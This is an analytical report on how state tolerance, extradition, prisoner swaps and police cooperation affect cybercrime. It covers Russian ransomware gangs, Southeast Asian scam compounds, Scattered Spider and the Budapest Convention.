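The case began with an attack on a German logistics company in September 2024, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. The attackers demanded $165,000 in bitcoin. German police secretly gained access to Qilin's network and K.'s computer, and learned that he was planning a trip to Japan. Jiji Press' *Germany Arrests "Qilin" Hacker Group Member Extradited from Japan* reported that Germany has no extradition treaty with Japan, but that Japanese law allows extradition without one and the Tokyo High Court approved the request. K. arrived in Frankfurt on 2 October. He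 has not been convicted.

Several other suspects have also ended up in Western courts:

- Aleksei Volkov, a Russian, broke into companies' networks and sold the access to ransomware gangs. Italian police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty in the United States in November 2025. In March 2026 a judge sentenced him to 81 months. His crimes caused more than $9 million in losses, according to Help Net Security's *Russian initial access broker helped ransomware gangs extort millions*.
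- Roman Khlynovskiy, a Kazakh, was extradited to the United States from Italy. Prosecutors say his group, the 8-Digits Team, stole data from hospitals and schools and demanded more than $500 million, as Help Net Security's *Suspected ransomware affiliate extradited to US over $500 million in extortion demands* reports. Ukrainian and Lithuanian authorities helped with the case, and his trial is due to start in January 2027, according to Voice of America's Ukrainian service.
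- Searzhudin Aktulayev spent 15 months in Cyprus between his arrest and his extradition to the United States in August 2026. He is accused of sending malware to about 80,000 users of a website for freelancers in 2016 and 2017, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026).
- Sergei Filimonov, a Russian web developer, was extradited from Georgia. American prosecutors accuse him of helping to run fake bank websites that led to the theft of $28 million, according to Notizie.it's *Cybercriminalità*.

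Denis Obrezko's case is different because he is accused of spying for the Russian state. He worked for the FSB from 2012 to 2017, according to an FBI affidavit, and later for a company that allegedly stole emails from governments in NATO countries. He flew to Thailand on 31 October 2025, and police arrested him in Phuket six days later. Thailand extradited him in June 2026, and he pleaded not guilty in Boston. If the allegations are true, his work for the state did not prevent his extradition. Bart van den Berg, a Dutch former crisis manager who dealt with one of the attacks, suggested to RFE/RL that Obrezko might have overestimated his protection.

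A government that publishes the name of every suspect it identifies will probably make fewer arrests. Putting a suspect on a most-wanted list embarrasses him and the country that shelters him, but it also gives him a reason not to travel. The German police caught K. because they kept quiet until he had left Russia, and the FBI's affidavit against Obrezko stayed sealed until his extradition.

Members of the same gang have fared very differently depending on where they were. German authorities have identified three other leading members of Qilin but believe they are in Russia, where a German warrant cannot be enforced. According to the US Department of Justice, a Ukrainian named Lytvynenko pleaded guilty in the United States to working for Conti. The Record's *Alleged Ryuk ransomware gang member arrested in Ukraine and extradited to US* reported that Ukraine extradited a suspected member of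 Conti's predecessor, Ryuk, to the United States after his arrest in Kyiv. Western investigators have also named Kovalev, but he is not known to have faced trial anywhere.

This is fairly strong evidence that tolerance protects people in Russia, because the comparison is between members of the same criminal businesses. The comparison is imperfect because leaders may hide their tracks better than employees do, but skill at hiding does not explain why someone remains free after the police have published his name.

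### How much travel matters

The FBI recorded 157 extraditions over 21 months, 121 per cent more than in the earlier period, and 84 other transfers of custody from abroad, according to Help Net Security. These figures cover the whole bureau and are not broken down by crime or nationality, so they do not show how many hackers it caught. RFE/RL reports that arrests of Russian hackers on American warrants have become less common since 2021. Suspects may have become more careful, or the pandemic and the war may have kept more of them at home.

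German investigators think eight people form the core of the Qilin group, according to UNN's *Germany extradited from Japan a Russian hacker*. One of them has been caught in the group's four years of activity. A rough estimate of a core member's risk of arrest is therefore 12.5 per cent over four years, or about 3 per cent a year.

Victims paid Qilin's attackers at least $140 million. If the operators kept a fifth, as LockBit's usually did, and shared it equally, each of the eight made about $3.5 million. For someone who would pay $1 million to stay out of prison, as in the earlier example, a 12.5 per cent risk of prison is an expected punishment of $125,000, much less than that income. He would have to value staying out of prison at more than $28 million for the risk to outweigh the income.

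This calculation is crude because it relies on a single arrest, and choosing a group in which somebody was caught probably exaggerates the risk. Expenses would reduce the profit, but the income figure may also be too low. Researchers at Rapid7 estimate that Qilin made $193 million in nine months, according to Cybernews' *Qilin hacker caught in Japan and handed over to Germany*. Even if the risk were several times higher, the business would still be attractive to somebody with these earnings.

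LockBit's affiliates also faced a real but modest risk of arrest. Prosecutors in New Jersey have charged seven alleged LockBit members, according to the US Department of Justice. Two affiliates pleaded guilty, and a third defendant, Rostislav Panev, a dual Russian and Israeli national, was extradited. Three out of seven overstates the risk, because prosecutors can only charge people they have identified. LockBit's leaked database contained 75 user accounts from a period of a few months. If each account belonged to a different person, three defendants would equal 4 per cent of that number, and LockBit had other affiliates in earlier years.

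Most offenders can bear to give up foreign holidays, though it is harder for those who got rich in order to enjoy them. Some who do travel are arrested abroad but not extradited, as when Oleg Nefedov was released in Armenia.

Cybercriminals who travel outside their safe haven therefore risk arrest, but this probably doesn't threaten the business. Arrests remove people with useful skills and sometimes yield evidence, such as Obrezko's laptop, phone and digital wallet, which Thai police seized. But a gang can replace a developer more easily than police can catch one. According to HuffPost Greece, the authorities had not announced a takedown of Qilin's infrastructure when K. arrived in Germany.

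### Prisoner swaps

Even cybercriminals imprisoned in the West may not serve their full sentences. Vladislav Klyushin, a Russian businessman with links to the Kremlin, was arrested in Switzerland in March 2021 and sentenced to nine years in the United States for trading shares using stolen company announcements. He returned to Russia in a large prisoner exchange in August 2024. The same exchange freed Roman Seleznev, a Russian politician's son who was serving 27 years for stealing and selling payment card data. In February 2025 the United States released Alexander Vinnik, who had pleaded guilty in a money-laundering case over the cryptocurrency exchange BTC-e, in exchange for the American teacher Marc Fogel.

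In January 2026, France exchanged Daniil Kasatkin, a Russian basketball player who had not been tried, for Laurent Vinatier, a French researcher in a Russian prison. French police had arrested Kasatkin at a Paris airport in June 2025 at America's request. He was suspected of belonging to a ransomware group that attacked American companies and federal agencies, according to *Basketballer Kasatkin detained in France exchanged for French national Vinatier* (TASS, 2026). He denied it. A Paris court approved his extradition, but the French prime minister never signed the order, according to *Russia exchanges jailed French academic for basketball player held in Paris* (News, 2026).

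The Kasatkin case shows why a country that arrests a hacker for the United States may not hand him over. France had a citizen, Vinatier, to bring home from Russia, and the victims of the alleged attacks were American. Russia had detained Vinatier a year before Kasatkin's arrest, so it did not detain him in order to recover Kasatkin. But a state that already holds foreign prisoners can offer to trade one when one of its own people is caught.

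Some prisoners are released without an exchange. Russia freed Stephen Hubbard, a retired American teacher, in October 2026, and RFE/RL's *US Citizen Accused By Moscow Of Fighting For Ukraine Released* reported that the release was framed as a goodwill gesture.

Recorded Future sees the swaps as a sign that Russia values important cybercriminals as political assets. Klyushin fits that description best, because American authorities linked him to a Russian military intelligence officer. Vinnik does not fit the idea that people who run money services are expendable. Russia may have wanted him back for what he knew or to show that it brings its citizens home.

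Prisoner swaps probably do little to reassure an ordinary affiliate. Even if one prisoner in ten were swapped halfway through his sentence, the average time served would fall by only 5 per cent. Someone with connections in the Kremlin may have a much better chance of being swapped, which would weaken the threat of a long American sentence.

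## How Russia compares with other countries, including those that host fraud compounds

Evidence from Russia alone can't show how much cybercrime the country would produce if its police tried to stop it. Other countries give a rough idea, because some of them actively arrest hackers and still have a lot of cybercrime.

### The World Cybercrime Index

Most of the internet addresses involved in cybercrime are in high-income regions, according to *Exploring the global geography of cybercrime and its driving forces*, but an address only locates a computer, and the offender may be somewhere else. For *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index*, Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues (2024) asked people who track offenders where those offenders live.

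The survey ran from March to October 2021, and 92 people completed it. All were investigators or intelligence officers with at least five years' experience of cybercrime. For each of five types of profit-driven crime, an expert could name up to five countries as the most significant sources. The expert then rated each country from 1 to 10 for the impact of its cybercrime and for the professionalism and technical skill of its offenders. A country's score for one type of crime is:

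*score = average rating × (number of experts who named it ÷ 92) × 10*

If 46 experts, half of those surveyed, named a country and their ratings averaged 8, it would score 8 × 0.5 × 10, or 40 out of 100. In the published results, a country's overall score is the average of its scores for the five types of cybercrime.

| Country and overall rank | Technical services | Attacks and extortion | Data theft | Scams | Money laundering | Overall |
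|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (1) | 82.2 | 81.3 | 65.2 | 21.7 | 41.6 | 58.4 |
| Ukraine (2) | 53.0 | 50.8 | 36.0 | 11.2 | 31.3 | 36.4 |
| China (3) | 40.2 | 24.2 | 34.9 | 15.8 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| United States (4) | 27.6 | 17.7 | 30.4 | 22.7 | 26.6 | 25.0 |
| Nigeria (5) | 7.9 | 8.4 | 23.0 | 52.2 | 14.9 | 21.3 |
| Romania (6) | 17.8 | 9.2 | 22.5 | 13.2 | 11.5 | 14.8 |
| North Korea (7) | 8.7 | 25.3 | 13.0 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 10.6 |
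| United Kingdom (8) | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 21.6 | 9.0 |
| Iran (11) | 8.6 | 10.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 4.8 |

The United States and Britain prosecute hackers, and Ukrainian police have helped foreign investigators arrest them. All three are in the top eight, so tolerance can't be the only thing that produces cybercriminals. The experts ranked the United States slightly above Russia for scams.

The overall ranks, however, obscure large differences between types of crime. Nearly half of Britain's points come from money laundering, which may have more to do with its banks than its hackers. For attacks and extortion, the category that includes ransomware, Russia's score is more than four times that of the United States and 17 times that of Britain. The index is therefore compatible with a weaker version of the haven argument, in which tolerance matters a lot for ransomware and less for other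 crimes.

### What the experts can and cannot establish

A country's score reflects how often experts named it and how highly they rated it, not how much crime it produces. Experts who named Britain rated it about 7.3 on average, compared with 8.8 for Russia, so the gap between the two countries' overall scores comes mainly from how often experts named each one. Russia received about two-thirds of its possible nominations and Britain about an eighth. Each expert could name only five countries for each type of crime, so a country that everyone considered the sixth-worst would score zero. This limit makes cybercrime look more concentrated than it is. The index also doesn't adjust for population.

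The experts' opinions are probably not independent either, because they read the same indictments and company reports, and many joined the survey on colleagues' recommendations. The survey was in English, and only eight participants came from Africa and three from South America. Bruce and colleagues checked whether experts were biased about their own countries and found that they rated them slightly higher, though not consistently.

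Still, the respondents had first-hand knowledge of offenders, and at least 75 of the 92 must have named Russia for attacks and extortion, since no rating can exceed 10. That is good evidence that many serious offenders lived there, but it does not explain why. Bruce and colleagues say that corrupt officials may protect criminals in some high-ranking countries, and the index does not separate these countries from those that merely fail to catch offenders.

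Russia, Ukraine, Romania, Belarus and Moldova are all among the index's top fifteen countries. Their governments treat hackers differently, but all five countries have a history of good technical education and poor pay, which Maurer thought explained much of the region's cybercrime. Federico Varese, one of the index's creators, says in the University of Oxford's *World-first cybercrime index ranks countries* (2024) that cybercrime is embedded in particular places, much as organised crime is. If he is right, gangs driven out of Russia might struggle to re-establish themselves elsewhere, which would support the claim that cybercrime could be eradicated. But it would also mean that many of the local causes would remain even if Russia changed its policy.

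The survey also took place before the invasion of Ukraine and before the fraud compounds of Southeast Asia became widely known. Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos are missing from its top fifteen.

### State hackers and their contractors

North Korea is the simplest case, because the state commits the crime itself. In February 2025 the FBI attributed the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit to North Korean hackers. TRM Labs estimates that Russian-speaking ransomware groups took about a third as much in all of 2023. United Nations investigators have linked such thefts by North Korea to its weapons programmes.

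So few North Koreans are online that a private gang there is hard to imagine. Bruce and colleagues told their experts to leave out state hackers, yet North Korea came third for attacks and extortion, probably because some experts counted state hackers anyway. Asking the North Korean police to arrest these hackers would be pointless, and foreign governments can only make the thefts harder to carry out or the money harder to spend.

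In Iran, some hackers seem to work for the state and also commit crimes for their own profit. In 2022, American prosecutors charged three Iranians with extorting money from victims including a domestic violence shelter. The US Treasury said the men worked for companies connected to the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. In 2024, the FBI warned that another group, which broke into networks for the Iranian government, was also helping ransomware affiliates for a share of the ransom. The FBI thought the government had probably not approved this, since the hackers worried about officials monitoring their cryptocurrency.

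Chinese contractors have also been accused of combining work for the state with hacking for their own profit. In 2020 American prosecutors charged employees of Chengdu 404, a Chinese company, over espionage, ransomware attacks and thefts from video-game companies. According to the indictment, one of them told an associate that his ties to China's Ministry of State Security protected him, and the two agreed not to hack targets in China. Another company, i-Soon, allegedly broke into some email accounts at the request of Chinese security agencies and into others on its own initiative, hoping to sell the contents to those agencies.

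These allegations have not been tested at trial, but they describe a closer relationship with the state than most Russian ransomware groups appear to have. A contractor has an employer and regular official customers, so his government can find him easily and could stop his private crimes by threatening his contracts. Conti's leaders had only occasional contact with the state and did at most a few unpaid jobs for it. The Iranian hackers' fear of monitoring suggests that working for a state does not necessarily give a hacker permission to steal for himself.

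### The scam compounds

Scam compounds are guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people abroad. Most are in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, and Chinese criminal groups run many of them. A worker typically contacts a stranger online, builds a friendship or romance over weeks, and then recommends a fake cryptocurrency investment. The victim may be able to withdraw some "earnings" at first. Criminals call this "pig butchering" because they build the victim's trust before stealing the money, as a farmer fattens a pig before slaughter.

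*China's Exploitation of Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, traces the compounds to illegal casinos. Many Chinese gangs moved their casinos to Southeast Asia after Xi Jinping began his anti-corruption campaign in 2012. When the casinos lost their customers and Chinese workers during the pandemic, the gangs used the buildings for fraud and trafficked people from elsewhere to do the work.

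An expert group convened by the United States Institute of Peace estimated that fraud compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar took in $43.8 billion in 2023, about 40 per cent of the three countries' combined official economic output. New Lines Institute's *Cybercrimes, Human Trafficking, and Cryptocurrency in Southeast Asia's Special Economic Zones* estimates $50 billion to $75 billion a year for a region that also includes the Philippines, and counts at least 300,000 workers. Even if the lower estimate is several times too high, the compounds earn far more than Russian-speaking ransomware groups do, so Russia may not be among the largest havens for cybercrime by income.

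The estimates are very rough, though. In July 2025 the commission estimated that Americans lost $5 billion to such scams in 2024, a figure it called very conservative. By March 2026 it was citing a Treasury estimate of $10 billion for the same year, in *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026).

### Who protects the compounds

In Myanmar, the protectors are armed groups and, allegedly, the army. The Karen National Army controls the area around Shwe Kokko, a town on the Thai border. Figures cited by the commission indicate that it receives about $192 million a year from the compounds there and passes half to the military government. The government's hold on the border is weak, but if it receives half the proceeds, incapacity alone can hardly explain why the compounds survive. Legis1 reports that the US Treasury has also sanctioned the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, another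 armed group, and four of its leaders for supporting compounds.

The Lao government openly owns 20 per cent of the Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone, which the Chinese businessman Zhao Wei operates and which houses tens of thousands of scam workers, according to the commission. In 2022 the government gave Zhao a medal for bravery.

The allegations about Cambodia concern people close to the top of the state. The commission reports that Hun To, a cousin of the prime minister, sat on the board of Huione Group, a financial company accused of laundering hundreds of millions of dollars from online scams. It also repeats reports that in 2017 Sar Sokha went into business with the tycoon Chen Zhi to build the Jinbei Casino, which became a large scam centre. Sar Sokha has been interior minister since 2023 and is responsible for suppressing the compounds. The Wall Street Journal's *How Cybercrime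 Became a Leading Industry in ‘Scambodia’* lists two Cambodian senators and an adviser to successive prime ministers among the alleged kingpins sanctioned by the United States or wanted by other countries. Cambodian officials deny complicity.

If these reports are accurate, the protectors share in the business itself. Nobody has shown anything comparable for the Russian state, though individual officers there may take bribes. Protectors who share in the business have more to lose by ending their tolerance, but they also have companies, bank accounts and buildings that other governments can find.

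#### The raids

Cambodia began a crackdown in July 2025 and later promised to eradicate online scams by the end of April 2026. In August 2026 it said it had closed more than 700 compounds and was holding over 3,400 suspects for trial, according to CNA's *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds* (2026). That is fewer than five suspects per compound. Many of the other workers may have been victims, and the police may have sent some home, but the figure is not evidence that the police caught many managers.

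By September an official was saying that the large compounds were gone, but CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026) notes that the government had not published a full list of the sites it raided. In October, The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) reported that the government had arrested hardly any of the powerful people whom the United States had linked to the industry. The Wall Street Journal found that many large operations had scattered, making them harder to track.

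Michael DeSombre, a senior State Department official, was more positive, telling senators in August that Chinese crackdowns over the previous six months had been "to some degree very successful" in reducing the number of compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar, according to The Record's *State Department says Trump raised cyber scam compound issue with Xi* (2026). His department had accused parts of the Chinese government of tacitly supporting the gangs, so he had no obvious reason to flatter Beijing.

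If Cambodia really did close hundreds of fraud compounds in about a year, it could have closed many of them earlier. This is strong evidence that it had left them open largely because it tolerated them, not because it was unable to close them.

### The Prince Group

Chen Zhi's case shows how quickly protection can end. Chen was born in China, became a Cambodian citizen and built the Prince Group, a conglomerate with property and banking businesses. In October 2025 the United States and Britain sanctioned the group. American prosecutors charged Chen with wire fraud and money laundering and seized about $15 billion in bitcoin, the largest forfeiture action in American history. They also alleged that the group had bribed officers of China's police and state security ministries for protection and warnings of raids. The Prince Group called the accusations against Chen baseless.

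Cambodia revoked Chen's citizenship in December, according to KBS World's *Alleged Scam Kingpin Arrested in Cambodia, Deported to China*. In January 2026 Cambodian police arrested him, and the government sent him to China rather than the United States. The foreign minister explained that Chen was a Chinese citizen who had obtained his Cambodian nationality illegally. China had set up a task force to investigate Prince Group as early as 2020, according to The Business Times' *Cambodia to keep up crackdown on scam centres*. In October Cambodia froze nearly $1 billion of the group's assets and began seeking Interpol notices for 29 more people, according to The Straits Times' *Anti-scam action sees US$1b in Cambodia’s Prince Group assets frozen* (2026).

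Within about three months of the American charges, Chen had lost the protection of Cambodia, which had made him a citizen. Both China and the United States had put pressure on Cambodia, and it is hard to say whose pressure mattered more. Its decision to send him to China suggests it was more anxious to please Beijing. This may also have suited Beijing because a trial in New York could have included evidence about the alleged bribes. The Record quotes unnamed experts who think China arranged some extraditions to keep scam bosses away from American investigators. That is plausible, but China could also have had ordinary reasons to want a Chinese suspect tried in a Chinese court.

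Unlike Cambodia, Russia does not depend economically on a larger neighbour whose citizens its hackers have been robbing. China has the kind of influence over Cambodia that the Mughal emperor had over England in Egloff's history, but no Western government now has such influence over Russia.

### Did Chinese pressure move the fraud to foreigners?

The commission argues that China cracked down mainly on compounds that defrauded Chinese citizens, and that the gangs responded by defrauding Americans. China raised the punishment that gangs could expect for defrauding its citizens but left it low for defrauding anyone else.

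The early history fits this well. The victims in the first reported pig-butchering cases, in 2018, were Chinese, and Chinese victims lost more than $500 million in the first eight months of 2019. In March 2021 China's police ministry released a video of young men, arrested for fraud in Myanmar, chanting that "Chinese don't scam Chinese", which some gangs adopted as a motto. A few months later China's highest court issued an opinion that fraud from abroad "targeting residents inside the country" was a crime. The commission reads this as implied permission to rob everyone else, and says gangs began to change their targets almost immediately.

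Russian hackers may avoid Russian victims out of loyalty or out of fear. The history of the Chinese gangs suggests that fear may be the reason, since they robbed their compatriots until it became dangerous and began to profess patriotism only afterwards.

For later years the commission relies partly on national totals. In 2024 China reported a 30 per cent fall in money lost to online scams, while American losses rose by about 40 per cent. These are percentages of different totals, so they can't show that fraud moved from Chinese to American victims. On the commission's lower estimate, American losses rose by about $1.5 billion that year. The Wall Street Journal gives a growth rate of 66 per cent for the higher estimate, which would mean a rise of about $4 billion. Without dollar figures for losses in China and other countries, nobody can tell how much of either increase came from fraud that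 would otherwise have hit Chinese victims.

The gangs also had other reasons to target foreigners in the same period. China banned cryptocurrency transactions and tightened control of its banks, which made its citizens harder to rob even where nobody was arresting the gangs. Americans are also richer than Chinese people, and translation software and chatbots made it much easier to deceive someone in another language. According to the commission, a Kenyan man trafficked into a compound in Myanmar described using ChatGPT to pose as a Texan cattle rancher.

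The gangs' hiring provides better evidence. After China-led crackdowns, compounds in Shwe Kokko started advertising for workers who spoke English, and gangs in Laos lured Indians who could write to Europeans and Americans. Cheaper translation doesn't explain this change, because it would have made such workers less necessary. The gangs seem to have deliberately moved to new victims, though they may have done so partly because those victims were wealthy.

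The three official American documents overlap so much that they are closer to one body of research than to three. The commission's report draws repeatedly on Tower's testimony in *China-Linked Transnational Organized Crime in Southeast Asia* (2025), which draws heavily on a United States Institute of Peace study. The commission repeated its argument in *Crossroads of Competition* (2025).

#### How far Beijing is responsible

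American officials differ in what they accuse China of. The House Select Committee on China's *Crime, Corruption, and Power* (2026) found neither direct state control nor a state-backed conspiracy. But in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, the committee's chairman spoke of the Chinese government's "deliberate failure" to act. According to Medill's *Representatives release bipartisan investigative report on Chinese-linked scam networks* (2026), he also said that a state-owned Chinese company had contracted with a criminal organisation to build large compounds. Such a contract would not by itself show that the company knew what the buildings were for.

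A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that fighting gambling and telecom fraud protected the common interests of the region's countries, according to Global Times' *FM responds to joint efforts with Thailand and Myanmar* (2025). Reuters' *China vows to reunite scam victims with families* reports that Myanmar handed over 31,000 suspects to China in 2023. *China says efforts to combat telecom and online fraud yield results* (2026), from the state broadcaster CGTN, reports that China executed four leaders of the Bai family, a criminal group based in northern Myanmar. These measures are much harsher than anything Russia has done to its ransomware gangs. Closing a compound can also protect foreigners, even if the police closed it for the sake of Chinese victims.

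In July 2024 China's highest court also made clear that defrauding people outside China is a crime, and state media have run campaigns to remind the public of it. But foreign victims almost never report to Chinese police, and the commission found only about 40 court cases over gangs inside China that exclusively targeted foreigners. In December 2025 the police ministry offered rewards for 100 suspects, all wanted for scams against Chinese citizens. The police and foreign ministries did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about fraud committed from inside China against foreigners, according to Mathieson in *US worried by rise in 'foreigner butchering' scams being run from China*.

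Every police force, including the FBI, gives priority to victims who can complain to it. This amounts to tolerating crimes against other victims when a government has the evidence, receives a request and still does nothing. Tower testified that China had refused to share information from phones and computers it seized in the compounds. An FBI official said in March 2026 that talks with China's police were at a very early stage, according to The Record's *US official accuses China of supporting, exploiting cyber scam crisis*. China's responses to future requests will be better evidence of whether it tolerates the fraud than the loss totals are.

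China's selective enforcement probably pushed some fraud towards foreigners, but the size of the effect is unknown and other causes contributed. The gangs have also moved. When Chinese police closed compounds near China's border with Myanmar, many reopened near Thailand. By March 2025 about 26 per cent of the people trafficked into scam centres were going to places outside Southeast Asia, and Interpol thinks West Africa could become a new regional centre. These operations have moved fairly easily even though they need buildings, guards and hundreds of workers. That weakens Varese's suggestion that cybercrime stays rooted in one place, at least for cybercrime that depends more on cheap labour than on rare skills.

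### Romania and Nigeria

Romania and Nigeria fit the thesis less well, because their police have worked with foreign investigators for years. Romania belongs to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and extradites its own citizens to the United States. In 2016 it extradited two leaders of the Bayrob gang, which had infected more than 400,000 computers, and an American judge later sentenced them to 20 and 18 years in prison. In 2021 Romanian police arrested two suspected affiliates of REvil.

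Romania nevertheless came sixth in the World Cybercrime Index and was in the top ten for all five types of crime. Its score for attacks and extortion was about a ninth of Russia's, but Russia has more than seven times as many people, so much of that gap might come from size. The score measures how often experts named a country, so dividing it by population would not give a reliable crime rate. Still, Romania would probably have ranked lower if willing police could nearly eliminate cybercrime.

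Nigeria's score for scams was more than twice that of any other country. Its anti-fraud agency, the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission, carries out joint operations with the FBI. In a worldwide operation against email fraud in 2019, police made 281 arrests, 167 of them in Nigeria. In December 2024 the agency arrested 792 people in one building in Lagos over romance and cryptocurrency scams. Those arrested included 148 Chinese nationals, which suggests that the compounds' methods had already reached West Africa.

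Nigerian police cooperate, but they are short of money and corruption protects some offenders, so a more effective force might achieve much more. Nigerian fraudsters, however, need little from any Russian service. Advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays a small sum in the hope of receiving a large one, began with letters and faxes, and it would almost certainly have survived even if Russia had arrested all its hackers.

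### Scattered Spider

The main counterexample from rich countries is Scattered Spider, a loose collection of mostly young, English-speaking hackers, many of whom live in the United States and Britain. They specialise in persuasion, as when a member phones a company's help desk, pretends to be an employee who has lost access, and gets the staff to reset a password. Others use SIM swapping, in which a phone company moves the victim's number to a SIM card the criminal controls, so that the criminal receives the victim's login codes.

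In September 2023 members of Scattered Spider attacked the casino companies MGM and Caesars. Caesars reportedly paid $15 million, while MGM refused to pay and suffered weeks of disruption. A year later Thalha Jubair and Owen Flowers broke into the computers of Transport for London, which runs the city's public transport. The attack affected 148 systems and cost about £29 million, according to Help Net Security's *Scattered Spider members jailed over Transport for London hack* (2026).

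Authorities in both countries largely responded as proponents of the haven argument would want. British police first arrested Flowers three days after the intrusion ended. He and Jubair pleaded guilty, and in July 2026 each received five and a half years in prison. The Hacker News' *Scattered Spider Hacker Gets 10 Years* (2025) reports that a US court sentenced Noah Urban to ten years in prison and ordered him to pay $13 million to victims, and that Spain extradited another suspect, Tyler Buchanan.

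The attacks continued after police arrested Urban and several others. Cybernews' *Scattered Spider hacker gets 10 years in federal US prison* reports that the group was blamed for attacks on Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods in 2025. Scattered Spider also joined forces with two similar groups, ShinyHunters and LAPSUS$. ReadWrite's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced after hack linked to MGM* quotes Paul Foster of Britain's National Crime Agency as saying that the agency had severely disrupted the threat, but that the danger from criminals in Britain and other English-speaking countries was growing.

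Age may be one reason prosecution did not deter them. Flowers was 16 or 17 when he attacked Transport for London, and Urban was about 18 when the thefts in his case began. Teenagers who hack partly to impress one another probably don't weigh a prison sentence as carefully as the economic model assumes.

#### How much they need Russian services

A defender of the thesis could reply that Scattered Spider depends on the haven. American agencies reported in 2023 that its members used ransomware from ALPHV, also called BlackCat. The young hackers were affiliates of ALPHV, whose operators spoke Russian. The FBI had linked many of ALPHV's developers and money launderers to DarkSide, the group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack.

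More recently, Scattered Spider has used DragonForce ransomware, according to an official warning described in TechRadar's *US judge sentences Scattered Spider member sentenced to 10 years in prison*. It is unclear where DragonForce's operators live, so the group's use of DragonForce is weaker evidence of dependence on Russia.

Some of Scattered Spider's crimes needed no ransomware. Urban's SIM swaps gave him direct access to victims' cryptocurrency. A hacker who has copied a company's files can also demand money without encrypting them. Without Russian-run services, the group would probably have collected fewer large ransoms, but it would still have existed, and its members would still have known how to deceive help desks.

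The clearest difference from the Russian groups is how long individuals stay free. Urban was arrested within a year of the last theft in his Florida case. Evgeniy Bogachev has been under American indictment since 2014 and Maksim Yakubets since 2019, and neither is known to have stood trial. Scattered Spider survived because new people replaced those in prison. Conti kept the same leaders long enough to rent offices and employ staff. A haven seems to matter most for organisations like Conti, which take years to build and need their managers to stay free.

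## What happened to cybercrime when cooperation or pressure changed

Countries differ in wealth, schooling and history as well as in policing, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of tolerance. It helps to look at the same countries and gangs before and after governments joined a treaty, Russia briefly cooperated with the United States, or Western police attacked the gangs' equipment without Russian help.

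### The Budapest Convention and denial-of-service attacks

Hui, Kim and Wang (*Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, 2017) studied what happened when countries began to enforce the Budapest Convention. They counted victims of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic, in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. During that period, 23 of the countries began enforcing the convention. The statistical model compared the number of victims in each country that joined with the number there before it joined and with the numbers in countries outside the treaty. It also adjusted for days when attacks were high everywhere, each country's own trend, and factors such as wealth, internet use and domestic cybercrime laws.

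Enforcing the convention reduced attacks by at least 11.8 per cent. The largest estimate, for countries that enforced the whole treaty, was 68.7 per cent, according to a summary from HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hui works. Twelve of the 23 countries had used reservations to opt out of parts of the treaty, and attacks on those twelve did not fall. A reservation about preserving stored data for foreign investigators stood out. If that result is right, attackers cared about whether police forces would help one another, and a new criminal law alone did not deter them.

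The benefit took time to appear. Converted into percentages, the study's estimates show about 28 per cent more attacks on enforcing countries in 2004, no clear difference in 2005, and between 22 and 34 per cent fewer in each of the next three years. Attacks were 19 per cent lower in a country's first year under the treaty than without enforcement, and 67 per cent lower in its fourth, though only countries that started by 2005 could reach a fourth year before the data end. Police may have needed practice, or the early joiners may have been improving their defences anyway. As a check, Hui and colleagues compared countries that started in 2006 with countries that never joined, before and after that year. The countries that started in 2006 had about 44 per cent fewer attacks than expected.

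The study also includes posts from hacker forums, which show that some hackers thought about foreign police. One advised using a relay server in a country that would not cooperate with the victim's country. Another wrote that he lived in Eastern Europe, "where cybercrime laws are very lax", and asked whether anyone had extorted money from businesses by flooding their websites with traffic. Others laughed at the idea that police would pursue anyone overseas. The posts illustrate the argument but don't prove it, because most date from 2009 to 2011, after the attacks in the study, and forum users like to sound fearless.

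Some attacks seem to have moved elsewhere. Countries outside the treaty suffered more attacks when a larger share of their network connections led to enforcing countries, while enforcing countries with many such connections suffered fewer. Displacement makes the treaty look more effective than it was. Suppose two countries each suffer 100 attacks a day and one of them joins. If ten attacks move to the other country, the member has 90 and the non-member 110. The member now has 18 per cent fewer attacks than the non-member, but the total hasn't changed.

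The study is limited as a test of the haven argument because it counts victims by country, not offenders, so it can't show whether an attacker in Moscow stopped, switched targets or never noticed the treaty. It also concerns a different crime in a different era. Someone who wants to flood any website can easily pick one in another country, but a ransomware affiliate who switches from American companies to those in a poorer country loses most of his income. The study is good evidence that cooperation between willing governments deters some attacks, but Russia's government was never willing to cooperate.

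### The American demand and the REvil arrests

Russia briefly cooperated with the United States after the Colonial Pipeline attack. At a summit in Geneva on 16 June 2021, Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that he said should be off limits. Just over two weeks later, REvil attacked the software company Kaseya and, through it, more than 1,000 businesses, according to DW's *US 'welcomes' Russian arrests of REvil ransomware gang* (2022). Biden telephoned Putin on 9 July and told him to act against criminals on Russian soil. Officials from both countries began talks about ransomware, but in September the FBI's deputy director said he had seen no sign of a Russian crackdown.

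Other countries acted against REvil before Russia did. Tech Newsday's *Russia Arrests REvil Ransomware Members At U.S. Request* reports that police and security experts from several countries took control of the group's servers in October 2021. On 8 November, American and European authorities announced indictments and arrests of suspected members, according to National Law Review's *Russian Federal Security Service Reportedly Detains Members of REvil Ransomware Group*.

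On 14 January 2022, Russia's FSB and police searched 25 addresses and detained 14 people, as Reuters' *Russia takes down REvil hacking group at U.S. request* (2022) reported that day. The FSB said it had acted at America's request and that REvil had "ceased to exist". A source told the news agency Interfax that Russia would not hand over its own citizens, according to *Russia arrests, dismantles REvil hacking group at US request*.

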